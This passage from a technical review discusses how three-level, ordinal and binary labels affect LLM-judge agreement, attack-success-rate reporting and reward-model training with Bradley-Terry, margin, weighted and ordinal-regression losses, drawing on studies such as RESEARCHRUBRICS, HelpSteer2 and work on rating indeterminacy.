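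GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-20B, which gave the most 0.5 verdicts, rank highest if a 0.5 counts as right and lowest if it counts as wrong. They also rank highest if the 0.5 verdicts are left out, but that isn't a fair test either, because a judge that gives 0.5 to the difficult plans is then scored only on the easy ones.

Verma and colleagues recommend keeping all three levels because they think the change in ranking shows that the 0.5 verdicts carry information about uncertainty. The evidence for this is weak. Their rule for removing the verdicts would have favoured hedging even if the judges had hedged at random. With only six judges, a rank correlation must also reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so 0.03 is compatible with anything from no relationship to a fairly strong one. The table does show that a merged score means little unless researchers report how they treated the middle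 level.

In the same data, the choice of cut can change how often judges agree. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B gave the same verdict 70% of the time, and nearly all their disagreements involved a 0.5. They agree 73% of the time if a 0.5 counts as a fail and 97% if it counts as a pass, but the higher figure is mainly because both judges then pass almost everything. Kappa is about 0.3 in both cases.

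Instructions for doubtful cases can also shift a judge's threshold for acceptance. When the judges had no correct plan to compare with, the standard prompt told them to give 1 unless they saw a clear violation. Verma and colleagues tried a default of 0.5 instead. On difficult tasks, this improved the judges' scores by one point or less when a strong model had written the plans, but by four to six points when a weak one had. With the more lenient default, the judges had given bad plans too much credit. A prompt for direct verdicts needs a similar rule for doubtful cases, and the best rule evidently depends on how many of the outputs are bad.

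### Different panels, different scales

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) report the largest collection of recent results on both formats. They tested judges on nine panels of human-rated material. Two panels, of students' chemistry answers and chatbots' replies to health questions, had only yes-or-no criteria. The other seven, which included learners' essays, dialogues and long answers to questions, mostly used ordered levels.

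The three main LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, matched the human labels on 70–80% of the yes-or-no criteria. On the panels with ordered levels, they matched between 14% and 72%. The judges never answered the same criterion in both formats, and the panels also differed in subject, criteria, raters and number of levels. These figures therefore don't show whether judges are better at giving verdicts than ratings, or how they would have done if they had given verdicts on the essays.

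The distribution of the labels also matters. On one panel of assistants' replies, giving every reply the most common level would have been right 60% of the time, while the three judges were right 39–55% of the time.

A difference in average level seems to explain much of the worst result, 14–30% on the essays. All three judges placed the essays lower on average than the human raters did, as they did on six of the seven panels. Part of this gap comes from how Rao and Callison-Burch combined the human ratings. They averaged each essay's ratings and rounded to the nearest level, rounding up the 47% of averages that lay exactly halfway between two levels. This raised the human labels by about a quarter of a level on average. Moving the judges' cut-points could correct a uniform shift, but probably not all of the disagreement, because the judges also ordered the essays differently from the raters.

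These judges were mostly too strict, unlike the judges of search results, which were too lenient. A team can't assume which way an LLM judge will err, so it has to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on its own task.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. One of them, Jev, was calibrated on the yes-or-no panels, meaning that answers it gave a probability of 0.8 were right about 80% of the time. A team using such a judge can ask for a direct verdict and still change the threshold for acceptance later. But a second opinion from an LLM would often have missed Jev's mistakes. Where Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors had been independent.

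### When more than one answer is reasonable

All these comparisons treat the human label as the right answer. That assumption fails if a rater thinks both "accept" and "reject" are reasonable, for example because the criterion is vague or the answer depends on context. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, study what happens when such a rater has to choose one answer. They later called the problem rating indeterminacy.

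If we leave careless mistakes aside, the chance that a rater says yes is

P(yes) = P(only yes is reasonable) + f × P(both are reasonable)

Here f is the chance that a rater chooses yes when both answers seem reasonable. It reflects how a rater resolves doubt, not what they think of the item. If people tend to say no when in doubt and a judge tends to say yes, they will give different answers even if they fully agree on which answers are reasonable.

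The table gives an invented example for one online comment. Each row shows how a group of people, or a judge asked many times, assesses whether the comment is toxic.

| | Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Both are | Says "toxic" when in doubt | Says "toxic" if forced to choose | Finds "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 70% |
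| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| Judge B | 30% | 70% | 0% | – | 30% | 30% |

Judge A agrees exactly with people about which answers are reasonable for the comment. Judge B treats only one answer as reasonable, but its forced answers match people's perfectly, so a team that compares forced answers will choose B. If the team wants to remove comments that at least half of people think could reasonably be called toxic, judge A makes the right decision about this comment and judge B makes the wrong one.

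To avoid this mistake, Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The published version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. In the worst case, the judge that ranked best on forced answers performed 31% worse than the one chosen by their method.

Different ways of resolving doubt can look like a cut-point shift, since one side says yes more often than the other. But a single new cut may not correct the difference, because f can vary from item to item in the model that Guerdan and colleagues use. For example, people might lean towards "toxic" when a doubtful comment is about religion and towards "not toxic" when it is about sport. However, the model assumes that all raters resolve doubt about a given item in the same way, which is a strong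 assumption for raters from different backgrounds.

Adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no question solves the problem if raters choose it whenever both answers are reasonable, and only then, because their answers give as much information as marking every reasonable answer would. A five-point scale doesn't have this property, because a rater can find any of 31 combinations of points reasonable and a single rating can't distinguish them. If a rater thinks 3 and 4 are equally defensible and the cutoff for acceptance lies between them, the derived verdict depends on habit just as much as a forced yes or no does.

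### Pass or fail, or a middle level

Many engineers who test AI products prefer pass-or-fail grading. *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (hamel.dev, 2025) gives their reasons: raters disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, choose middle values to avoid hard decisions, and spend time debating which number to give. Having only two options forces them to decide. The page also argues that detecting a difference takes a larger sample with ratings than with verdicts.

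These reasons come from practice, and the page offers no measurements. The point about sample size conflicts with the earlier calculations, in which verdicts required a larger sample than ratings, but it could still be true if raters were much less consistent on the longer scale. The worry about middle values may apply more to people than to LLM judges, since Girrbach and colleagues found that their judges' ratings clustered near the top. The claim that verdicts are quicker is plausible and would be easy to test.

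For teams that want to track gradual improvement, hamel.dev recommends several narrow pass-or-fail checks instead of one rating. A reviewer might record that an answer contains four of the five expected facts, without having to decide what a rating of 4 means. But the number of checks passed is itself an ordinal scale, from zero to five in this example, so the team still needs a cut-point to accept or reject the whole answer.

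Adding up checks can also put outputs in the wrong order. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* gives each criterion a weight, and any adequate report must satisfy those weighted 4 or 5. Suppose a question has one essential criterion weighted 5 and three optional ones weighted 3 each. A report that fails the essential criterion and satisfies the others scores 9 out of 14, or 64%. A report that satisfies the essential criterion and one other scores 8 out of 14, or 57%. Anyone asked directly for a verdict would reject the first report, but no cutoff on the total could reject it and accept the second. The team would have to reject any report that fails an essential criterion, whatever its total.

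Supporters of a middle level argue that forcing a decision hides doubt instead of removing it. People who favour pass-or-fail grading tend to think raters should overcome doubt by thinking harder. Guerdan and colleagues are concerned with doubt that remains after careful thought, because the criterion or the item allows more than one answer. Both kinds exist, and a team can find out which it has by asking several careful raters about the same doubtful items. If the raters soon agree after discussion, forcing a choice does little harm. If they still differ, the team needs to rewrite the criterion or record the doubt.

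A middle level is useful only if everyone knows what it means. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, it means that a report meets part of a criterion. In *AgentJudgeBench*, it usually means a minor fault, although Verma and colleagues interpret it as uncertainty. For Guerdan and colleagues, "maybe" means that yes and no are both reasonable. It makes sense to fail an incomplete answer if the criterion requires completeness, but an item on which both verdicts are reasonable should perhaps go to a person. If one label covers both cases, no single rule for converting it into a verdict will suit both.

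Both sides lack an experiment in which the same judges and the same experts give both direct verdicts and three-level ratings on the same items. Yu and colleagues came closest, but they tested only models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and collected human labels in only one format. Until someone runs such a test with stronger judges, a team with the resources has reason to include a clearly defined middle level in its ratings. The team can later merge that level into accept or reject, as long as it decides in advance which one, but it can't identify the doubtful cases from verdicts alone.

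### Counting harmful responses

The choice of cutoff affects published results most visibly in safety testing. Developers send a model prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and report the share of attempts that succeed, known as the attack success rate. If the judge gives each response a score, someone has to choose the score at which a response counts as harmful. Guerdan and colleagues call such a cutoff a policy decision. In the Civil Comments dataset, for example, a comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters call it toxic.

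The choice of cutoff can change which of two models looks safer. Suppose a judge scores responses from 1 for harmless to 5 for extremely harmful. Model X gets a 3 for 5% of its responses, a 4 for 5% and a 5 for 15%. Model Y gets a 3 for 20%, a 4 for 15% and a 5 for 5%. If only a 5 counts as harmful, the rates are 15% for X and 5% for Y. If a 4 also counts, both are 20%, and if a 3 counts too, they are 25% and 40%. Even if every score is correct, a single rate can't show that X fails less often but more severely.

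The choice of scale can have a similar effect. Jo and colleagues collected toxicity scores on several scales. If a benchmark had used these scores and counted the top third of each scale as toxic, its toxicity rate would have been at least twice as high on scales with zero in the middle as on scales without negative numbers.

When harmful responses are rare, the judge's false alarms can make up most of the reported rate. If a share r of responses is truly harmful, the expected rate is

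reported rate = hit rate × r + false-alarm rate × (1 − r)

Suppose 2% of a model's responses are harmful, and the judge has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The benchmark will report that 6.7% are harmful. If the developers halve the true rate to 1%, the reported rate falls only to 5.9%. With a stricter threshold for calling a response harmful, which gives a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reported rates would be 2.4% and 1.7%. The stricter threshold misses more harmful responses but comes closer to the true rates and shows the improvement more clearly.

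A judge can also get the rate nearly right while getting many individual responses wrong, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out. Guerdan and colleagues therefore separately measure the difference between the judge's rate and the human rate, and how often the judge makes the same decision as people about a single item. On the 2019 search passages, Llama overestimated the share of relevant passages by only 8 percentage points, yet 30% of its verdicts were wrong. Such errors might be tolerable for comparing overall rates, but not for deciding which responses to block.

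## Training reward models on graded preferences

Errors in individual judgements also matter in training, because a reward model learns from each one. Many of these judgements are comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt, picks the better one and often says how much better it is. This graded preference is an ordinal rating of the pair, and dropping the strength turns it into a binary choice. Developers can use the strength in several ways, but theorists disagree about whether doing so helps.

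### What the Bradley-Terry loss leaves out

The Bradley-Terry model takes the scores, called rewards, that a reward model gives to two responses and turns their difference into a probability:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which converts log-odds back into a probability. A difference of 0 gives A a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. If the annotator preferred A, the loss for the pair is

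loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B)

Training adjusts the model to lower the total loss over all pairs. The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the rewards are equal, 0.31 when A's reward is higher by 1 and 0.05 when it is higher by 3. The gradient that pushes the two rewards apart is equal in size to the probability the model still gives to the wrong answer, which is 0.50, 0.27 and 0.05 in these three cases.

When "much better" and "slightly better" are both recorded as "better", they have the same effect on the loss. For either label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the rewards widens, even if A is only slightly better and its reward is already 3 higher. The strength of a preference can then affect the rewards only through disagreement between annotators. If 95% of them prefer A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is higher by ln(0.95 / 0.05), or 2.94, and if 60% do, it is lowest at 0.41. With one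 annotator per pair, the model has to estimate the level of disagreement from similar pairs.

Some developers record how strongly annotators prefer one response to another, but use little of that information in training. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, annotators for the language model Llama 3 chose between four strengths of preference. Its developers treated the top two alike in training and discarded pairs with the other two.

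### Margins, weights and soft labels

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three ways in which developers have added strength to the Bradley-Terry loss. The developers of Llama 2 subtracted a margin m from the difference:

loss = −ln σ(r_A − r_B − m)

The training loss subtracts a margin from the difference between the two responses' reward scores. The margins tested were 3, 2, 1 and 0 for pairs rated "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". When the model already scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the gradient of the loss with respect to that difference has a magnitude of 0.88 for a "significantly better" pair and 0.27 for a "negligibly better" pair, so training pushes the scores apart more strongly for the "significantly better" pair.

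The HelpSteer2 paper, which describes a public dataset of human preferences, instead multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that one judgement of "significantly better" counts as much as three of "slightly better". A third method converts each grade into a probability that A is better, called a soft label, for example 95%, 85%, 75% or 65%. Unlike the ordinary loss, the loss with soft labels is lowest at a particular difference between the two responses' rewards, which is 2.94 for the strongest grade and 0.62 for the weakest.

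All three methods assume distances between grades, which the labels do not specify. Suppose one annotator finds A significantly better than B, and two others find B slightly better than A. The table shows the reward difference that minimizes the total loss for these three judgements.

| Method | r_A − r_B | Response with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| Strength ignored | −0.69 | B |
| Margins of 3 and 1 | −1.03 | B |
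| Weights of 3 and 1 | 0.41 | A |
| Soft labels of 95% and 75% | −0.07 | B |

A wins only under the weights, because there one strong judgement counts for more than two weak ones. With a weight of 1.5 instead of 3, B would win. Margins can't make A win, however large the margin for the strong judgement is, because no single pair can push with a force above 1. The annotators didn't say how many slight preferences a strong one is worth, so the developer's choice of method and numbers decides which response the model will favour.

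### Learning the thresholds from the data

Afsharrad and colleagues replace these choices with ordinal regression. They use the cumulative model described earlier, with the reward difference s = r_A − r_B in place of latent quality. The probability of a grade, which covers the stretch between two thresholds, is

P(grade) = σ(upper threshold − s) − σ(lower threshold − s)

The lowest grade has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to maximize the probability of the annotators' grades.

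For example, suppose a seven-grade scale has thresholds at −3, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 3. If A is ahead by 1, the probability of "better" is σ(3 − 1) − σ(1.5 − 1) = 0.881 − 0.622, or about 0.26. The table gives the whole distribution for that pair and for a pair in which A is ahead by 3.

| Grade for A | Thresholds | Probability if s = 1 | Probability if s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much worse | below −3 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
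| Worse | −3 to −1.5 | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Slightly worse | −1.5 to −0.5 | 10.7% | 1.8% |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Better | 1.5 to 3 | 25.8% | 31.8% |
| Much better | above 3 | 11.9% | 50.0% |

The loss is −ln of the probability of the annotator's grade. For "much better", this is −ln σ(s − 3), the margin loss with a margin of 3, so the top threshold acts as a margin learned from data. The other grades also have an upper limit on s. For a "slightly better" pair, the loss has zero gradient at s = 1, the middle of that grade's range, and at s = 3 it pulls the two rewards closer together, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would push them further apart.

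The learned thresholds still depend on assumptions. The model estimates distances from how often annotators' grades overlap, assuming noise of a particular shape. It also applies the same thresholds to every annotator, even though people differ in how freely they use the ends of a scale.

The model also needs a constraint on the scale of its rewards and thresholds. Multiplying them all by 10 leaves every reward difference in the same stretch, but raises the probability of "slightly better" at the middle of its stretch from 0.24 to 0.99. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair falls in the right stretch, enlarging all the rewards and thresholds can always lower the loss. They therefore add a penalty on large thresholds. Without it, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

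### Results with seven grades

Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models from three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two datasets with seven grades of preference, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested the reward models on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which measure how often a reward model gives the better response a higher reward. Three of the training methods used ordinal regression. The symmetric version places thresholds at equal distances on either side of zero, so swapping the two responses reverses the grades. The asymmetric version learns each threshold separately. The all-threshold version treats each threshold as a yes-or-no question and adds up the losses. The table averages the published scores over the six combinations of language model and dataset.

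| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margins | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Weights | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |
| Ordinal regression, symmetric | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Ordinal regression, asymmetric | 75.1% | 60.1% |
| Ordinal regression, all-threshold | 75.3% | 60.7% |

The symmetric version has the highest average on both benchmarks and comes first in 7 of the 12 individual comparisons. But its lead over the best of the three older methods in each comparison averages only 0.2 percentage points, ranging from 4.1 points ahead to 3.9 behind. Its main advantage may be that a team doesn't have to find out which older method suits its data.

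These differences could also be largely due to chance, because Afsharrad and colleagues used a single random seed. The symmetric and asymmetric versions differ only in having three or six free threshold parameters, yet their scores differ by up to 7.9 points. That is a large effect for three extra parameters in a model with billions, and it may come partly from unstable training. The all-threshold results are also in doubt because the published formula gives "about the same" and "slightly better" an identical loss, which may be a misprint or may have affected the scores.

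None of these comparisons includes the plain Bradley-Terry loss, so they don't show how much the grades helped. Afsharrad and colleagues compared the plain loss with the symmetric version only once, on RewardBench, after training one of the language models on HelpSteer2. The model trained with the plain loss made 433 errors, and the one trained with ordinal regression made 282. When the plain model preferred the wrong response, that response's reward was too high by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model.

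Afsharrad and colleagues describe this as an 87% reduction in the severity of errors. However, the penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing in the plain loss fixes the scale of the plain model's rewards. If the plain model's reward differences were several times larger for correct and incorrect pairs alike, its errors would look more severe without being larger relative to its typical reward difference. Dividing each model's errors by its typical difference would give a fairer comparison.

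Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether thresholds could be added after training. They took finished models that used margins, weights or soft labels, kept their rewards fixed and fitted thresholds to predict the seven grades. On 448 new pairs, these models predicted the exact grade 11–16% of the time and came within one grade 37–49% of the time. The model that learned rewards and thresholds together predicted the exact grade 30% of the time and came within one grade 73% of the time.

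Fitting the thresholds on the same pairs used to train the rewards probably exaggerates this gap, because a model usually separates familiar pairs more widely than new ones. With margins, the average error was 0.99 grades on the training pairs but 2.18 on the new ones. Fitting the thresholds on pairs the model had not seen would show how much of the problem comes from a shift in the thresholds. If many errors remained, the fixed rewards would also have put pairs in the wrong order.

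The symmetric version still performed well when Afsharrad and colleagues randomly moved grades up or down by one step. Even when they moved every training label, its RewardBench average stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for unaltered labels. But a one-step move never turns a preference for A into a preference for B, and moves in opposite directions tend to cancel out. This is therefore a much milder test than using labels from annotators who consistently overstate their preferences or sometimes choose the wrong response. When the researchers replaced labels with random grades, performance matched the original with 25% of labels replaced and declined at higher percentages.

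### What it means for a loss to be consistent

The error that a team cares about, such as how many grades a prediction is off by, changes in jumps and is hard to minimise directly, so training minimises a smoother loss instead. In *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2017) studied when such a loss is consistent for a given error, meaning that minimising the loss always leads to the lowest possible error when the data are unlimited and the model can make any prediction for any item.

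The best prediction depends on how error is measured. Suppose 42% of annotators give an item a 1, 13% a 2, 5% a 3, 5% a 4 and 35% a 5. Predicting 1 matches the annotators' grades most often. Predicting 2, the median, minimises the average distance from their grades. Predicting 3, the whole number nearest the mean of 2.78, minimises the average squared distance.

Pedregosa and colleagues prove that the standard logistic forms of both kinds of loss that Afsharrad and colleagues use, the cumulative and the all-threshold, are consistent for average distance. At every boundary on the scale, a model that minimises either loss predicts a grade on the side where more than half of the labels lie, so it also gives the majority's derived verdict at any cut-point. In the example, 55% of annotators gave a grade below 3, so a cut at 3 should reject the item. The median would reject it, but the rounded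 mean would accept it.

Consistency concerns predictions and labels in the same format, so it does not show that two formats agree. Annotators might grade a response 4 but reject it when asked directly. That disagreement exists before training, and a consistent loss will still lead to a model that accurately predicts the 4.

Consistency also does not show which loss works better with limited data. The symmetric and all-threshold losses scored differently in the experiments, although theory places both in the same class. In the main theorems, a model can set the boundaries separately for each item, whereas Afsharrad's reward models use one set of thresholds for all pairs. Pedregosa and colleagues treat such restrictions separately and give sufficient conditions for two losses.

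### The theory that favours more levels

Liu and colleagues made an earlier case for graded preferences. They turn each grade into a soft label between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.8 when A is "slightly better". They assume that the labels are unbiased, meaning that for every pair the average label equals the share of people who prefer A. Individual labels may be far off as long as their errors cancel out. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. The average guess was 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

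If 80% of people prefer A, unbiased labels could take these forms:

| Labels allowed | Labels given to the pair | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 for 80%, 0 for 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 for 60%, 0.5 for 40% | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 | 0.8 for everyone | 0.8 | 0 |

The expected loss depends only on the average label, so with unlimited data all three formats lead to the same reward model. With limited data, noisier labels give the model more accidental patterns to fit. Liu and colleagues measure this risk with Rademacher complexity, which is roughly how closely a family of models can fit random labels of +1 or -1. A lower value gives a tighter bound on how much worse a model may do on new data than on its training data.

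They prove that finer labels have a complexity no higher than coarser ones if randomly rounding the finer labels could produce the coarser ones without changing the average. The complexity of any unbiased graded labels therefore falls between that of binary labels, which is the highest, and that of an oracle that reports the exact share of people who prefer A. The result concerns a bound, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular model trained on finer labels will be more accurate.

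Liu and colleagues tested the ordering using a strong reward model as the oracle. They converted its reward differences into probabilities and used those probabilities to draw binary, three-level and five-level labels. They then trained two small language models, with five runs for each kind of label. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from the training data, and on held-out pairs from the training dataset.

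| Labels | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, RewardBench | Llama, held-out pairs | Gemma, held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 81.9% | 87.0% | 93.8% | 94.0% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% | 93.3% | 93.7% |

On RewardBench, the results followed the predicted order, although Gemma did barely better with five levels than with three. Allowing ties accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain for Llama and three-quarters for Gemma. On held-out pairs, the differences were no larger than the usual variation between runs.

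Liu and colleagues drew these grades from the oracle, not from people or an ordinary LLM judge, in a way that made them unbiased by construction. The experiment therefore could not test whether real raters are less consistent when they have more options. In the example, every simulated annotator with five levels gives exactly 0.8, as if each one knew how the whole population would vote. A real annotator has only a personal opinion, and may say "much better" one day and "slightly better" the next.

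Real grades could also be biased in ways that more data would not correct. Suppose 90% of people prefer A, but annotators describe A as "slightly better" and the team records 0.8. The target reward difference would then be 1.39 instead of 2.20. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators what each grade means, for example that 75% of people would prefer A if it is "slightly better". This would give the number a clear meaning, but annotators would have to predict other people's opinions, and the experiments did not test whether they can.

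Liu and colleagues also varied the share of tied pairs while keeping the number of training pairs at 32,768. Including 25% ties raised RewardBench accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% for Gemma but made almost no difference for Llama, and larger shares had no consistent effect. Ties had a clearer effect on how well the models' probabilities matched the oracle's. For Llama, the loss measured against the oracle fell from 1.04 without ties to 0.33 with 25% ties. Tied pairs pull rewards together, which probably kept the model from becoming overconfident.

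### When binary comparisons recover a ranking better

In *When Less Is More*, Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) reach the opposite conclusion about ranking. They compare two ways of scoring the same graded comparisons. One adds up the grades, counting, for example, 2 for "A is much better" and −2 for "B is much better". The other keeps only the signs, so each comparison counts as 1 or −1. With either method, A ranks higher than B if the total is positive.

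The result depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared average score divided by the variance of the scores. Suppose A wins 60% of its comparisons with B. With signs alone, A's average score is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The ratio is 0.04 / 0.96, or about 0.042. The table compares signs alone with two patterns of grades. In both patterns, the distribution of strengths is the same whichever item wins. The last column uses a normal approximation.

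| Scores for each comparison | Average | Variance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Comparisons needed to match 100 binary ones | Chance of the wrong order after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs only | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.042 | 100 | 2.1% |
| Half of strengths are 1, half are 2 | 0.30 | 2.41 | 0.037 | 112 | 2.7% |
| Five-sixths are 1, one-sixth are 5 | 0.33 | 4.89 | 0.023 | 183 | 6.6% |

Grades raise the average score but raise the variance more. A few strong judgements in favour of the weaker item can outweigh many mild ones in favour of the stronger item. Among scales with strengths from 1 to 5, binary scoring has its greatest advantage under the pattern in the last row.

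Xu and colleagues prove that, as comparisons accumulate, adding only the signs of the grades (1 or −1) makes the chance of a wrong order negligible compared with the chance when adding the grades themselves. They extend the result to rankings of many items. Their proof excludes ties, assumes the ranking comes from simple totals, and applies only once there are enough comparisons. In some of their simulations with two items, adding the grades worked better when there were few comparisons. This may be partly because they count a tied total as a failure, and totals of 1s and −1s tie more often.

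They also tested both methods on film ratings from the MovieLens website. For each pair of popular films, they took the difference between each user's two ratings, left out ties, and used 70% of the users' differences to predict which film the remaining users preferred. The signs of the differences predicted these preferences better than their totals did, by a highly significant margin. But the test favours signs because the correct answer is the film most people prefer. If most users slightly prefer one film and a minority strongly prefer the other, the total may correctly identify the film with the higher average rating and still be marked wrong.

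### Whether a stronger grade means a larger gap

The two theories differ mainly in what they assume about the strength of a preference. In Xu and colleagues' model, the quality gap affects which item wins, but once the winner is known, the gap has no effect on the grade. Among votes for A, "much better" is therefore as common when A is far ahead in quality as when A is barely ahead, so the grade adds noise to the total but no information about the gap.

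Liu and colleagues' assumption rules this out. Suppose 90% of people prefer A. On each side, half of the votes are strong (labelled 1 for A or 0 for B) and half are mild (0.75 or 0.25). The average label is then 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.80, but unbiasedness requires 0.90. Unless a pair is evenly split, both theories can hold only if every label is 0 or 1, which leaves no grades to compare.

Ordinal regression also assumes that annotators give stronger grades when the gap between two responses is larger. With the thresholds in the earlier example, "much better" makes up 19% of the grades in A's favour when A is ahead by 1 and 54% when A is ahead by 3. A team could check its data by having many annotators compare the same pairs. If "much better" is no more common among votes for the preferred response when annotators mostly agree than when they are closely split, the grades probably reflect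 annotators' habits, and the team should not add them up.

The existing evidence is only suggestive. Xu and colleagues note that large margins are rarer than small ones in basketball scores, film ratings and GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. That fits their model, but it would also happen if large gaps in quality were rare. On HelpSteer3, Afsharrad and colleagues' symmetric model predicted the exact grade for about 55% of validation pairs. A model that always identified the better response but picked one of the three strengths at random would be right a third of the time. Preference strength therefore seems to depend at least partly on the responses, unless one strength makes up most of the labels.

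Even if Xu and colleagues' assumption holds, it is no reason to avoid collecting grades, because a team can discard the strengths before ranking anything. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues asked people only which response was better, and neither did the studies that merged existing ratings. These studies therefore don't rule out that people might choose a different winner when they don't also have to say how much better it is.

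## Turning ratings of single responses into training labels

Graded preferences require someone to compare two responses, but many datasets contain only ratings of single responses. Developers can train on these ratings in at least three ways. They can train a reward model to predict the rating itself (regression), use a cutoff to turn each rating into an accept or reject label, or subtract one response's rating from another's and treat the higher-rated response as the winner.

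### Two pairs of ratings

Suppose a rater using a five-point scale gives both responses to one prompt a 3, and the two responses to another prompt a 4 and a 3.

| Method | Rated 3 and 3 | Rated 4 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | both rewards pulled to 3 | rewards pulled to 4 and 3 |
| Cut at 4 | both rejected | one accepted, one rejected |
| Cut at 3 | both accepted | both accepted |
| Subtraction | tie, usually discarded | the 4 wins |

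If the rater slightly preferred one of the two 3s, none of these methods can recover that preference. Regression also trains the model to treat them as equal. For the second pair, it sets a target gap of exactly 1, which assumes evenly spaced categories. A cut at 3 loses the order of the second pair, while a cut at 4 gives a 4 and a 3 the same labels as a 5 and a 1. Subtraction keeps the order but discards the level, so a 5 against a 4 produces the same label as a 2 against a 1.

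Subtraction can also create false preferences. Suppose two equally good responses lie on the boundary between 3 and 4, and the rater gives each a 4 half the time. Their ratings will differ half the time, and subtraction will then mark one as preferred. These errors cancel out over many similar pairs, but a reward model trained on only a few such pairs will learn some of them.

Subtracting one response's rating from another's has an advantage when raters differ in leniency. If one rater always gives a point more than another, the extra point cancels out when that rater scored both responses. With regression or a fixed cutoff, the extra point counts as higher quality. The advantage disappears if different people rated the two responses.

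### The same responses rated and compared

The best evidence on subtraction comes from Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025). *HelpSteer2-Preference* adds preferences to the ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset. Annotators saw a prompt with two responses and rated each response for helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale, numbered 0 to 4 for training. They then chose the better response and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could call both responses invalid.

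Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair and rounded the result. They dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely, and pairs whose average rounded to zero. This left 6,766 pairs for training.

The preferences correlated at 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings, but the two did not always match. About 27% of pairs had equal helpfulness ratings, and in 45.5% of those the annotators still consistently preferred one response. Subtracting one rating from the other would therefore miss a preference in about 12% of all pairs. In another 7.4% of all pairs, the ratings differed by at least one point but the annotators had no consistent preference, so subtraction would indicate a preference they did not have.

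Wang and colleagues take the first group as support for their view that comparisons separate responses more finely than ratings do. But chance could explain much of this group. If annotators can't tell two responses apart and pick one as "slightly better" at random, three annotators will all pick the same response 25% of the time. With four annotators, at least three will agree 62.5% of the time, and with five, at least three always will. Since only the three most similar judgements counted, any pair on which three annotators agreed by chance would appear to show a consistent preference.

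### Whether converted pairs make weaker reward models

Wang and colleagues trained all their reward models from the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and tested them on RewardBench. They trained the Bradley-Terry models either without the strength of preference, with it as a margin, or with it as a weight.

| Training | Labels | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
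| Bradley-Terry, strength ignored | preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, margins | preferences | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, weights | preferences | 92.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with weights | ratings, then preferences | 93.7 |
| Regression, then Bradley-Terry with weights | ratings, then pairs made by subtracting ratings | 92.9 |

The best model trained only on ratings and the best trained only on preferences scored almost the same. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as training uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference.

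The last two rows compare collected preferences with converted ones. Collected preferences raised the regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, while converted pairs left it at 92.9. The regression model had already learned from the ratings behind those pairs, so we would not expect them to add much. This result shows that preferences contain information the ratings lack, but not how well a Bradley-Terry model would do if it learned from converted pairs alone. Wang and colleagues call their early experiments with such pairs "comparatively lackluster" but give no scores.

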